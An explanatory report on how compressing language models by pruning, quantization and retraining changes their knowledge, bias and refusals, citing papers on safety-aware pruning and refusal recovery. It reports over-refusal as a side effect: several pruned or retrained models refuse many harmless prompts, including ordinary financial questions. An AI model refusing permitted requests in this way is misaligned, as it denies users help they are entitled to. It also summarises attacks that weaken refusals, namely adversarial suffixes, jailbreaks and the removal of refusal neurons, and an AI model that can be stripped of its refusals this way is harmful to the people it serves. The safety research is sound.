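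Qwen2.5-7B held up better here too. Under the same 2:4 pruning, its ethics score fell only from 83.8% to 82.2%, but its robustness score fell from 67.1% to 56.5%, a loss of about a sixth. Von Rad and colleagues found a loss of under 3% for the same model, method and pattern, using tests from the same benchmark suite. Lin and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text instead of C4, which may explain part of the difference. With 4-bit storage, none of Qwen's four scores fell by more than about 2.5 points.

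They also compared quantizing a model with choosing a smaller one. Qwen2.5-1.5B in 4-bit GPTQ form beat the intact Qwen2.5-0.5B on all four measures, with an ethics score of 78.6% against 65.7%. They estimate that the quantized model often takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per token on a consumer graphics card. Pruning Qwen-3 models gave the opposite result on GSM8K, where the smaller intact model was the better choice.

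Average accuracy can also stay level while a model starts missing questions it used to get right. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 pruning and quantization methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects from the famous to the obscure, between 22% and 35% of the right answers became wrong under mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ or Wanda at 30%. Llama originally answered 26% of the questions correctly, so out of 1,000 questions it would lose 57 to 91 of its 260 right answers. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the compressed model must have got many other questions right that it used to miss. Some of the changes in both directions were probably borderline guesses, but a user who relied on one of the lost answers would still notice.

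Relative to what the original models knew, pruning removed more of the well-known facts than the obscure ones. Under the 2:4 pattern and the looser 4:8 pattern, models' retention of obscure facts was 23 to 40 percentage points above their overall retention, while their retention of well-known facts was 4 to 14 points below it. The pruned models were still most accurate on well-known facts. A floor effect may explain part of the difference in retention, since a model that knew few obscure facts to begin with keeps whatever accuracy it gets from guessing.

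The models' confidence was little help in spotting the new errors. Wu and colleagues rescaled each model's confidence to match how often the model was right. Under mild to moderate compression, the median confidence in answers that had turned wrong was still around 0.4 to 0.6. A service that passes doubtful answers to a larger model would miss many of these errors.

Changes in bias can cancel out in the same way. Wu and colleagues used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations to one sex. After they removed 15% of a model's layers, its preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 7 points on the examples about men and fell by about 9 on those about women, so the overall score hardly changed. Quantization to 3 bits with a method called OmniQuant had a similar effect, with a rise of 6 points and a fall of 4. Scores for single occupations changed much more. When SparseGPT pruned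 Llama in the 2:4 pattern, the preference for the stereotype fell by 53 points for "secretary" but by only 2 points overall. The 95% interval for "secretary" is wide, from a fall of 78 points to a fall of 14, because the test has few sentences about each occupation. The largest change among many such small groups is also likely to be large partly by chance. The shifts for men and women are based on far more examples, so they are better evidence that a steady average can hide real changes.

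## Choosing what to prune so that refusals survive

Wanda and SparseGPT usually calibrate on about 262,000 tokens of web text, going by the default sample size in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025). Very little of that text will show someone asking for help with a crime and being refused, so a weight that matters mainly for harmful requests can get a low score.

Suppose we use Wanda to remove one of two weights. The first is 0.3, and its input has a norm of 2 on web text, so it scores 0.6. The second is 0.8, but its input has a norm of only 0.5 on web text, so it scores 0.4 and Wanda removes it. On an equally long sample of harmful requests, the second input might have a norm of 5. The second weight would then score 4.0, and Wanda would keep it.

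Pruning can remove other abilities in the same way. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that coding ability collapsed when pruning calibrated on C4 removed 60% of the weights, although earlier work had found C4 competitive for code at moderate sparsity. Refusals can depend on a small share of a model's weights, so removing a few of the wrong ones may do a lot of damage. This may not hold for every model. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* tested a model with half its weights set to zero and found that it genuinely refused at the same rate, about 32.5%, whether the researchers disabled parts that seemed critical for safety or parts picked at random.

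Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the effect of calibration text. They used Wanda to remove half the weights from two Llama models, calibrating once on ordinary instructions without safety-related prompts and once on harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse, first without and then with an adversarial suffix, which is text designed to defeat refusals. The last column gives the average score on five common-sense and reading tests.

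| Version | Plain requests not refused | With adversarial suffix | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 16% | 9% | – |
| Pruned, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 61.2 |
| Pruned, refused requests | 17% | 13% | 59.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 1% | 1% | – |
| Pruned, ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% | 61.7 |
| Pruned, refused requests | 1% | 4% | 61.4 |

Calibrating on refused requests prevented most of the added vulnerability to suffixes and lowered the average ability score by at most 1.7 points. But the calibration and test requests both came from AdvBench, and Chhabra and Khalili did not measure over-refusal. Their ability tests also left out arithmetic, which Wanda damaged most in Llama-3.1-8B.

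### Protecting channels when a request looks harmful

A developer who changes the calibration text still chooses only once which weights to prune for all future requests. *Probe Pruning* (Le, Diao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses again for each batch of requests, partly because fixed choices depend so heavily on the calibration text. When an older method removed 40% of the channels in Llama-2-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.5 after calibration on similar text and 38.9 after calibration on C4.

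At each block, probe pruning first runs a small part of the batch, such as half the tokens from 5% of the requests. It combines the results with stored calibration figures to score the channels, then runs the whole batch without the lowest-scoring ones. The probe uses about 1.5% of the intact model's computation. The method reduces arithmetic but not the memory needed for weights, because the next batch may need different channels.

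Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, added a safety check and called the result Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning. It measures each channel's energy, the sum of its squared values over the requests and tokens. The score of channel k is

Iₖ = Eₖ × √(Σᵢ Wᵢₖ⁴)

where Eₖ is the energy and the Wᵢₖ are the weights that carry the channel to the block's outputs. Ordinary probe pruning keeps the channels with the highest scores. The new method also stores typical energies for harmful and for benign prompts, and checks which of the two the current batch resembles more.

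To compare them, it divides each set of energies by its total, so that the values add up to 1, and applies the same formula that distillation uses to compare a student with its teacher, Σ p log(p/q). Take a model with three channels. The shares of energy are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for harmful prompts, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for benign prompts and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for the current batch. The batch's distance is 0.05 from the harmful pattern and 0.27 from the benign one. If the gap of 0.22 exceeds a set margin, the method protects the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, which Patel and colleagues expect to include the circuits behind refusals. (Their printed inequality subtracts the distances the other way round, which would protect the wrong batches, but their description of the check matches the example.)

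At a pruning ratio of 0.3, a layer with 1,000 channels keeps 700. When the check detects a harmful batch, it reserves 300 places for protected channels and fills the other 400 by score. Patel and colleagues tested this on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. Llama-2-7B-chat had a refusal rate of 57% with the safety check, 38% with ordinary probe pruning and 32% with random pruning. For the other two models, they describe the gains in relative terms:

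| Model | Gain in refusal rate over probe pruning | Gain over random pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 37% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 13% | 48% |

The paper's text labels the second row as Llama too, but the figures evidently belong to Qwen. Llama's 50% relative gain equals 19 percentage points. Without the unpruned models' refusal rates, it is hard to tell how much of the damage the check prevents.

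A higher refusal rate could also come from refusing more harmless prompts. Patel and colleagues give no over-refusal score, but they compare the pruned models' decisions with those of the intact models. If their false acceptance rate is the share of originally refused prompts that the pruned model answers, we can use their other figures to estimate the share of originally answered prompts that it refuses. For Qwen, that share is about 18% under ordinary probe pruning and 16% with the safety check. For Llama, the estimates are 44% and 27%. So the check probably doesn't work by making the models refuse everything, although the Llama estimates are uncertain because the paper's text and table give different values for some of the underlying numbers.

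Although the individual prompts differed, the stored patterns and the test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, so a harmful request in a very different style might not trigger the check. The tests also used batches of 20 prompts. If the check classifies each batch as a whole, one harmful request among 19 harmless ones could go undetected.

The computational saving is modest. Llama reached a refusal rate of 50% at an estimated 10.3 billion operations per token, about three quarters of what an intact seven-billion-weight model needs. Patel and colleagues did not test knowledge, arithmetic or coding, so the loss in capability is unknown.

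### Removing weights linked to unsafe answers

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (April 2026) used pruning to make a model safer than the original. The method adapts Wanda's score to compare how much each weight contributes to the model's own unsafe and safe answers, then removes weights that matter much more for the unsafe ones. It prunes one component at a time and stops after removing about 3% of all weights.

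The table shows each model before and after pruning. Llama Guard 4, an automatic classifier, labeled answers as safe or unsafe. Another model scored the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, stored in 8 bits | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
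| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, weakened by fine-tuning | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

After pruning, every model gave unsafe answers much less often. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Pruning made it more likely to produce refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide" and less likely to produce the first token of an unsafe answer. Its loss on the harmful prompts themselves hardly changed, so the model probably still understands them.

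The side effects are larger than the paper's phrase "minimal utility loss" suggests. Mistral-7B now refuses nearly half of the harmless prompts that look harmful, twice as many as before. Mistral-Small's answers are only about as good as those of the intact Mistral-7B, a model less than a third of its size. The quality score is also a poor measure of specific abilities such as arithmetic.

Pruning 3% of the weights saves essentially no computation. Processing an input with Mistral-7B took 35.0 milliseconds before pruning and 34.9 after. Even a chip that could skip every zero would save at most about 3% of the multiplications. The method can still use less computation than other ways of making a model safer. A safety prompt of 775 tokens eliminated unsafe answers from Mistral-7B, but it raised the processing time to 81.4 milliseconds and over-refusal to 59.7%. The pruning took 41 minutes and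 18 gigabytes of chip memory, and a faster version with slightly worse results took under eight minutes. The 8-bit result suggests that developers can combine the method with quantization, but the researchers did not combine it with pruning heavy enough to save computation.

The results depend on the example answers used to choose the weights. The researchers sorted the answers into groups and took one from each. After pruning, 2.2% of Mistral-7B's answers were unsafe with 32 groups and 7.0% with 256. The test prompts did not duplicate the prompts used for pruning, but many had similar wording. Four kinds of jailbreak, which had succeeded about half the time on the original model, still succeeded between 0.7% and 21.8% of the time after pruning.

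In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also released in April, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that much smaller cuts can work. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. This sharply reduced harmful answers under most of the jailbreaks they tried and largely preserved other abilities, with the biggest loss in following instructions. Weights chosen from examples of one harm, such as malware, also reduced answers about others, such as hate speech, so it is less important for the examples to cover every kind of harm. But the pruned models refused more harmless requests, including ordinary questions about financial advice. Orgad and colleagues present the work as insight into how models produce harmful answers, and don't consider it ready to deploy.

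### Training refusals to rely on more of the network

Another approach is to prepare the model before anyone prunes it. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained models to refuse while temporarily switching off some of the neurons that the models' refusals relied on. A neuron here is one channel inside a feed-forward layer. The training taught the model to prefer the better of two answers to the same request. They switched off more of these neurons in stages, so the model had to learn to refuse using the rest of the network. At the end they switched all the neurons back on, so the finished model has the same size and speed as the original.

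Researchers attacked Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-4B by removing neurons important for refusals. They scored the answers to 313 harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a fully useful harmful one. After the attack, the original Llama-3-8B scored 0.81, and a version trained with such neurons switched off scored 0.11. The weakest result was for Llama-3.2-3B, where the training lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.33. On Gemma, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.23. The same training lowered Gemma's score only to 0.52 with no neurons switched off and to 0.50 with random ones off, so most of the benefit came from switching off the relevant neurons.

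The method depends on finding the right neurons, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that current techniques miss some and include others unrelated to safety. To check whether the models had merely adapted to one technique, they attacked the models using another that picks neurons differently. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 0.84 to 0.03, but Qwen's fell only from 0.89 to 0.44. The protection therefore carries over to other ways of choosing neurons, but not equally well in every model.

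Over-refusal hardly changed. Out of 100 harmless prompts containing words such as "kill", refusals rose from two to four for Gemma, fell from five to one for Llama-3-8B and from three to one for Qwen, and stayed at four for Llama-3.2-3B. These differences are small enough to be chance. The test was also fairly easy, because the training included 150 harmless prompts from the same collection. General knowledge suffered little, with MMLU changes ranging from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.7. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test arithmetic or coding.

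They also did not test pruning done for efficiency, such as Wanda, SparseGPT or the removal of whole layers. A model whose refusals draw on more of the network could plausibly keep more of them under such pruning. Encouragingly, Llama-3-8B's score rose only to 0.25 when the attack removed three times as many neurons. But a low score after heavy removal can also mean that the model no longer writes sensible text. *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar training method on ten model configurations and met this problem when it raised the share of deleted neurons to 10%, at which point the judge model rated every output invalid.

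Efficiency pruning also changes far more of the model. Wanda at 50% sets weights to zero throughout the network, including the attention parts, which the targeted attacks left alone. Layer removal is a severe test as well. In the small models that Dhoka and colleagues pruned, refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51%. The missing experiment is to prune the original and specially trained versions of Llama-3-8B in the same way, then compare their refusals, over-refusals and incoherent answers. It would take little compute, since Wanda can prune a model of that size in under a minute.

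## Cutting a model down and then retraining it

After losing half its layers, Llama 3.1 8B does no better than guessing on many standard tests, so developers retrain a model after a cut like this, usually by distillation from the original. Nvidia used about 194 billion tokens to make each of its Minitron models from Llama, while Dhoka and colleagues repaired four smaller models with between 1 million and 4.5 million tokens, partly on laptop graphics chips. The retraining data largely determined which abilities came back at both scales, including the ability to refuse requests.

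### Fewer layers or narrower ones

Depth pruning removes whole blocks, while width pruning keeps every block but deletes channels, the individual positions in the list of numbers a layer works on. Deleting a channel removes a row or column from every matrix that reads or writes it.

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, describe how Nvidia tried both on Llama 3.1 8B. The original has 32 blocks, with 4,096 channels running between them and 14,336 inside each feed-forward part. One student kept 16 blocks at full width. The other kept all 32 blocks but only 3,072 and 9,216 channels. Each feed-forward matrix in the narrower student shrank from

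4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 58.7 million weights to 3,072 × 9,216 ≈ 28.3 million

so it lost more than half its weights although neither side lost more than 36% of its length. Both students ended up with about 4.5 billion weights in total.

The depth-pruned student runs faster than the width-pruned one. A chip has to finish one block before it can start the next, so 16 wide blocks take less time than 32 narrow ones. Sreenivas and colleagues measured average speed-ups of 2.7 times for the depth-pruned student and 1.8 times for the width-pruned one. With 16-token answers, von Rad and colleagues measured 1.9 times for depth pruning and 1.7 times for width pruning.

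The key-value cache differs too. For every token, the original stores a key and a value for each of 8 attention groups in each block, at 128 numbers apiece and two bytes per number:

32 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

Halving the number of blocks halves the memory the cache takes up. The width-pruned student kept all its attention heads, so its cache is no smaller than the full model's. In a conversation of 50,000 tokens, that cache takes up about 6.6 gigabytes, against 3.3 for the depth-pruned student. The difference doesn't show up in memory tests on short texts. Von Rad and colleagues measured about 13.7 gigabytes for both students with a text of 4,096 tokens. The 4-bit versions of the full model needed only 10.5 gigabytes, so a developer whose only problem is a shortage of memory has little reason to prune this way.

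Width-pruned models run slower than depth-pruned ones but keep more of the original model's ability. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reimplemented both Minitron pruning methods, applied them to Llama 3.1 8B and retrained the pruned models on web text by ordinary next-token prediction, without a teacher model. The table shows scores on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives 25 on either test.

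| Retraining tokens | HellaSwag, depth | HellaSwag, width | ARC-Challenge, depth | ARC-Challenge, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 28.6 | 24.0 | 22.6 |
| 10 billion | 61.9 | 70.9 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| 30 billion | 66.8 | 74.2 | 39.8 | 45.2 |
| 50 billion | 69.0 | 75.7 | 40.0 | 48.5 |
| 250 billion | 72.9 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 48.8 |
| 500 billion | 74.5 | 78.1 | 45.8 | 50.6 |
| Original model | 78.9 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 53.4 |

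The two pruned models perform equally badly before retraining, but the narrower one recovers much faster. After 50 billion tokens it scores higher on both tests than the depth-pruned model does after 500 billion. Its perplexity is also lower, 7.47 against 7.83. A likely reason is that each block uses the output of the previous blocks, so a model with half the blocks has half as many steps to compute each token.

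Most of the recovery comes early in retraining. Training on the first 10 billion tokens raised the narrower model's HellaSwag score by 42 points, and the next 490 billion raised it by another seven.

Xu and colleagues also trained the same small architectures from random weights to measure how much the inherited weights help. The depth-pruned Llama averaged 61.9 on eight tests after 10 billion tokens of retraining, while a model of the same shape trained from scratch reached 60.7 after 50 billion. By 500 billion tokens the gap had narrowed to 1.9 points (69.2 against 67.3). The advantage also shrinks as more of the model is removed. In a separate series based on the researchers' own 8-billion-parameter model, a student with only two blocks left did no better than one trained from scratch, although a width-pruned student of similar size still led by five points.

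Training from scratch looks better if the tokens used to train the parent model are counted too. A small model trained on 250 billion tokens beat models pruned with either Minitron method from a parent trained on 200 billion, then retrained on 50 billion more. It did slightly worse than models made with two other structured methods, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, so the result depends on the pruning method. For most developers the parent's tokens don't matter, because Meta has already trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens and gives the weights away.

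### How Nvidia spent 194 billion tokens

Nvidia did not have the text Meta used to train Llama. Sreenivas and colleagues found that a teacher model gives poorer guidance on text unlike its training data, perhaps because the frequencies of tokens differ. So they first fine-tuned the original model on about 100 billion tokens of Nvidia's own data, a step they call teacher correction.

Next they used 1,024 samples of text to choose what to cut. For width, they kept the channels with the largest activations. For depth, they removed runs of consecutive blocks and measured the effect on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was 59.5% after they removed blocks 16 to 31, but 50%, the same as guessing, when they instead removed the 16 blocks that had looked least important when judged individually.

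Finally, they distilled the corrected teacher into each student over 94 billion tokens, using only the teacher's output probabilities. In tests on a larger Minitron model made from the 12-billion-weight Mistral NeMo, distillation worked better than ordinary training, and careful pruning gave a much better starting point than random weights.

Here are the two students before and after instruction tuning, with Meta's own models for comparison. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs, and IFEval tests whether it follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

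| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Depth-pruned student | Width-pruned student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base models | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K, base models | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| MMLU, tuned models | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K, tuned models | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval, tuned models | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| IFEval, tuned models | 80.4 | 66.8 | 79.5 |

Distillation restored most of the knowledge in both students, but the depth-pruned one solved only a third as many arithmetic problems as the original. Instruction tuning, which included a round of maths and code, restored most of its arithmetic ability, but its programming remained far behind. Suitable data seem necessary for recovery but not enough for every skill.

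The training loss may explain part of the gap between depth and width pruning. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), an earlier paper on the Minitron method, recommends width pruning for models of up to 15 billion weights. It also advises developers who remove many layers to train the student on the teacher's intermediate values as well as its outputs. Nvidia removed half the layers here and matched only the outputs, so matching the intermediate values too might have helped the depth-pruned student. But width pruning still did better in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, who used no teacher for either model.

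Von Rad and colleagues suggest that losing depth itself hurts reasoning, regardless of which layers are removed. Their evidence is weak because they set about a tenth of Llama's weights to zero, in either the first or the second half of the model, which is very different from removing layers. Their results are also hard to believe, since the model kept only 10% or 11% of its reasoning score, but it kept 40% when Wanda zeroed half of all its weights.

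They also had to estimate the training time. At an assumed 0.3 to 1 million tokens per second, 194 billion tokens take 2.3 to 7.5 days on 256 chips. From this range they picked 140 hours for the depth-pruned student and 120 for the width-pruned one, reasoning that the narrower model learns faster. But both students trained on the same number of tokens, and the narrower one is slower per token, so its estimate should probably be the higher one. At $2 per chip-hour, 140 hours would cost about $72,000. A second student made from the same parent would be cheaper, because it can reuse the corrected teacher and skip about half the tokens.

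### Why refusals fell from 87% to 36%

In tests by von Rad and colleagues, the depth-pruned Minitron kept 92% of Llama's knowledge score and 47% of its reasoning score, while the width-pruned one kept 95% of the knowledge score and 61% of the reasoning score. The depth-pruned model refused 35.95% of requests for misuse and the width-pruned model refused 35.60%, compared with 86.97% for the original. Taken at face value, these results show that cutting and retraining removed more than half of Llama's refusals but left its knowledge nearly intact.

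That reading is almost certainly wrong. Sreenivas and colleagues started from the base version of Llama, which had not been trained to refuse requests, and the students they released are also base models, with "Base" in their names. They tuned versions to follow instructions for their own tests, but the paper announces only the release of the base weights. Von Rad and colleagues write that they tested the open-source students. Their reference model, however, was the aligned Llama. It solved 76.8% of GSM8K problems, much closer to the 83.8% that Nvidia measured for the aligned version than to the 48.6% for the base version.

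So the drop from 87% to 36% mostly reflects the difference between a model that had learned to refuse and two that had not. A base model may still decline some requests, since web text contains refusals. To isolate the effect of pruning, someone would have to run the same misuse prompts on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. If it also refuses about 36% of them, pruning and retraining did not lower the refusal rate.

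The mismatch affects other scores too. The width-pruned student solved 51.6% of GSM8K problems in the tests by von Rad and colleagues, while Nvidia's tuned version solved 79.8%. On an instruction-following test, the two students kept only 49% and 45% of the original's score, as expected for models not trained to follow instructions. Their knowledge scores are probably the most reliable, because a base model can take multiple-choice tests without special training.

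The mismatch also undermines the earlier comparison, in which a Llama pruned with Wanda refused more than twice as many misuse requests as the width-pruned Minitron. The Wanda-pruned model was made from the aligned model, so the pruning methods may not explain any of the difference.

A developer who downloads one of these students still has to teach it to refuse, and the 140-hour estimate doesn't include that work.

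### Low-Rank Clone, with a tenth of the tokens

Low-Rank Clone starts from an aligned teacher, which makes its refusals more informative. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens*, designed it to avoid throwing channels away. Instead, the method blends the teacher's channels into a smaller number of new ones. Each weight matrix of the student is the teacher's matrix multiplied by a learned projection P:

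W(student) = W(teacher) × P

Suppose one row of the teacher's matrix is (0.8, 0.5, −0.3) and the student has room for two channels. Ordinary width pruning might delete the third weight and leave (0.8, 0.5). A projection can add half of the third channel to the first new channel and a fifth of it to the second, which gives

(0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5, 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.2) = (0.65, 0.44)

The student still has two channels, but they retain part of the third. Training adjusts the projections and a few scaling parameters, while the teacher's weights stay fixed. Afterwards, the developer multiplies the teacher's weights by the projections once to get an ordinary small model.

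The training loss teaches the student to predict the next token, match the teacher's output probabilities and reproduce the teacher's intermediate values inside every block. The intermediate values in the feed-forward parts mattered most. When Hao and colleagues dropped them from the loss, the student's predictions stayed worse throughout training. The student largely recovered when they dropped the attention values instead.

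The table compares the 4-billion-parameter student made from Qwen2.5-7B with the two Minitrons, using measurements by von Rad and colleagues. Retention is the smaller model's score as a percentage of the original's.

| | Minitron, depth | Minitron, width | Low-Rank Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 194 billion | 194 billion | about 20 billion |
| Knowledge retained | 92.3 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
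| Reasoning retained | 47.0 | 61.4 | 57.3 |
| Instruction following retained | 49.4 | 44.7 | 91.1 |
| Misuse refused by the original | 87.0% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Misuse refused by the student | 36.0% | 35.6% | 81.2% |

The token count for the clone is approximate because Hao and colleagues list 18 billion in their results table and 10 billion in the text. At their reported training speed, eight chips process 20 billion tokens in under three days, though a student of this size would probably take longer.

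The clone's lead in following instructions more likely comes from its teacher and its fine-tuning than from soft pruning, which von Rad and colleagues credit. The teacher already followed instructions, and Hao and colleagues then fine-tuned the clone on UltraChat, a collection of conversations, while the Minitrons had neither advantage.

The clone also kept nearly nine tenths of its teacher's refusals, although none of the datasets that Hao and colleagues name for its training is a safety collection. The refusals may have carried over with the teacher's weights. In one experiment, the researchers found the 50 feed-forward neurons that were most active in the teacher on factual questions and switched off the same positions in the student. The student's score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, while switching off 50 random neurons made no difference. The student evidently stores facts in the same positions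 as the teacher, and the same might be true of refusals, though the experiment didn't test that. Qwen's refusals are also fairly robust in general. Wanda's 2:4 pruning, which cut Llama's refusals of misuse to 60%, left Qwen's at 84%.

However, the clone refused more harmless prompts than its teacher, and it scored 1.65 on a test of handling private information, compared with the teacher's 42.95. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the low privacy score to a failure to follow the test's instructions.

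Mathematics suffered most. The clone's score fell from 86.7 to 64.3 on GSM8K, and from 75.6 to 15.8 on the harder MATH-500. Its training text was mainly educational web pages, which rarely include worked competition problems. Hao and colleagues' average scores don't show this weakness because they come from multiple-choice tests. On those tests, their 1.7-billion-parameter clone, made with 20 billion tokens, beats Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion, by 65.0 to 63.2. On GSM8K, however, von Rad and colleagues measured 36.4 for the clone and 69.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, which is a reasoning model. A developer who needs a small model for arithmetic would therefore do better to download an existing one. The claim of 1,000 times fewer tokens also leaves out the text used to train the clone's teacher.

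### What a few million tokens can repair

Dhoka and colleagues used a budget about 40,000 times smaller than Nvidia's. They removed two of the 16 blocks in each of Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, seven of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and four of the 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B. All four models were already aligned, so here a fall in refusals does reflect the pruning.

To choose the blocks, they measured how much each one changes the numbers that pass through it. A block's influence is one minus the cosine similarity of its input and its output. If a block turns (3, 4) into (4, 3), the similarity is

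(3×4 + 4×3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

and the influence is 0.04, which makes the block a good candidate for removal. The score takes no account of what the change is for. Removing two low-influence blocks from Llama was enough to destroy its function calling, the ability to write a correct request to an outside tool. The share of correct calls went from 54% to zero.

The retraining data came from six pools covering function calling, arithmetic, structured output (valid JSON), instruction following, safety and general instructions. The simplest mix used equal amounts of each. The unpruned model wrote all the answers, and where correctness was easy to check, as in arithmetic, the researchers kept only the correct ones. They then trained LoRA corrections on all the remaining blocks. Each cell in this table gives the percentage of the original score right after pruning, after one million tokens of retraining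 and after 4.48 million.

| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0 → 88 → 90 | 0 → 54 → 62 | 5 → 93 → 77 | 4 → 97 → 98 |
| Arithmetic | 7 → 38 → 58 | 0 → 21 → 29 | 6 → 15 → 34 | 2 → 21 → 37 |
| Structured output | 6 → 149 → 133 | 4 → 73 → 75 | 21 → 90 → 95 | 49 → 77 → 86 |
| Instruction following | 43 → 67 → 70 | 20 → 58 → 59 | 33 → 70 → 77 | 66 → 71 → 73 |
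| Knowledge | 76 → 115 → 115 | 57 → 67 → 67 | 87 → 96 → 94 | 72 → 81 → 80 |

Function calling came back quickly, perhaps because it is largely a matter of format. Llama even got better at structured output than it had been before pruning. Arithmetic recovered slowly and was still improving when the budget ran out. Knowledge didn't improve at all after the first million tokens. A few thousand examples can't replace facts that went missing with the blocks, while Nvidia's 94 billion tokens of distillation contained plenty of facts to relearn. (Llama's knowledge score of 115 means little, because the original was close to guessing on this test.)

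These results probably overstate how much capability retraining usually recovers. The arithmetic pool came from the training split of GSM8K, the same dataset as the test, and the other pools also resembled their tests. The cuts were also lighter than Nvidia's, removing an eighth to a quarter of the blocks.

Dhoka and colleagues also tried to plan the mix of training data. They used 21 short runs to estimate how fast each ability would recover, then divided a million tokens accordingly. The short runs took another 3.48 million tokens. Using those tokens for a longer run with equal shares worked as well or better in every model, because an ability that recovers slowly looks the same in a short run as one that doesn't recover. The choice of which weights to train mattered more. Fully tuning only the last three blocks did about as well as LoRA on Llama but clearly worse on the other three models.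 A single trial of 300,000 tokens for each option was enough to pick the better one.

### What safety examples restore, and their price

Pruning cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. Some of this drop may come from garbled replies, which count as compliance because the test identifies refusals by searching for stock phrases.

Whether the refusals return depends on the data, because distillation penalises the student for differing from its teacher only on the training text. If one token in 10,000 comes from a refusal, and the student's loss on those tokens is 5 points higher than it should be, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. Restoring the refusals would therefore barely lower the loss, and would not lower it at all if the data contained no harmful requests.

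The Qwen runs show what happens as the share of safety data grows. Dhoka and colleagues print over-refusal for every mix but unsafe refusals for only some of them. The others follow from the balanced score, which is the average of unsafe prompts refused and harmless prompts answered. The original Qwen scored 0.73. After a million tokens in equal shares it kept 96% of that, or 0.70, and answered 41% of harmless prompts, so it must have refused

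2 × 0.70 − 0.41 = 0.99

of the unsafe ones. The same sum reproduces the rates that the paper does print, to within a point.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety share of the data | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 97% | 51% |
| Planned mix, 1 million tokens | none | 50% | 6% |
| Mix weighted by damage, 1 million | about 5% | about 68% | 9% |
| Equal shares, 1 million | 17% | about 99% | 59% |
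| Equal shares, 4.48 million | 17% | about 98% | 52% |

The 5% is also an estimate. That rule gives each pool tokens in proportion to how much of the corresponding ability pruning destroyed. The safety pool gets few tokens because the balanced score cannot fall much below one half even if a model stops refusing altogether, so the damage looks small.

The safety data took up only about 167,000 tokens, less than a millionth of what Nvidia used, and including it hardly affected the other abilities. With the planned mix, which included no safety data, retention was about four points higher for each of function calling, structured output and instruction following, and two points lower for arithmetic. The overall difference was within the noise.

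The main drawback was over-refusal. The student was trained on answers from the original Qwen, which refused half of the harmless prompts that look harmful, and it learned this habit together with the useful refusals. More training didn't remove it, since 4.48 million tokens only brought the student's over-refusal back to its teacher's level. With a 5% share, the student kept over-refusal at 9% and still refused two thirds of the unsafe prompts, the best balanced score in the table. For a service that could do real damage by answering, the 99% refusal rate on unsafe prompts might still be preferable.

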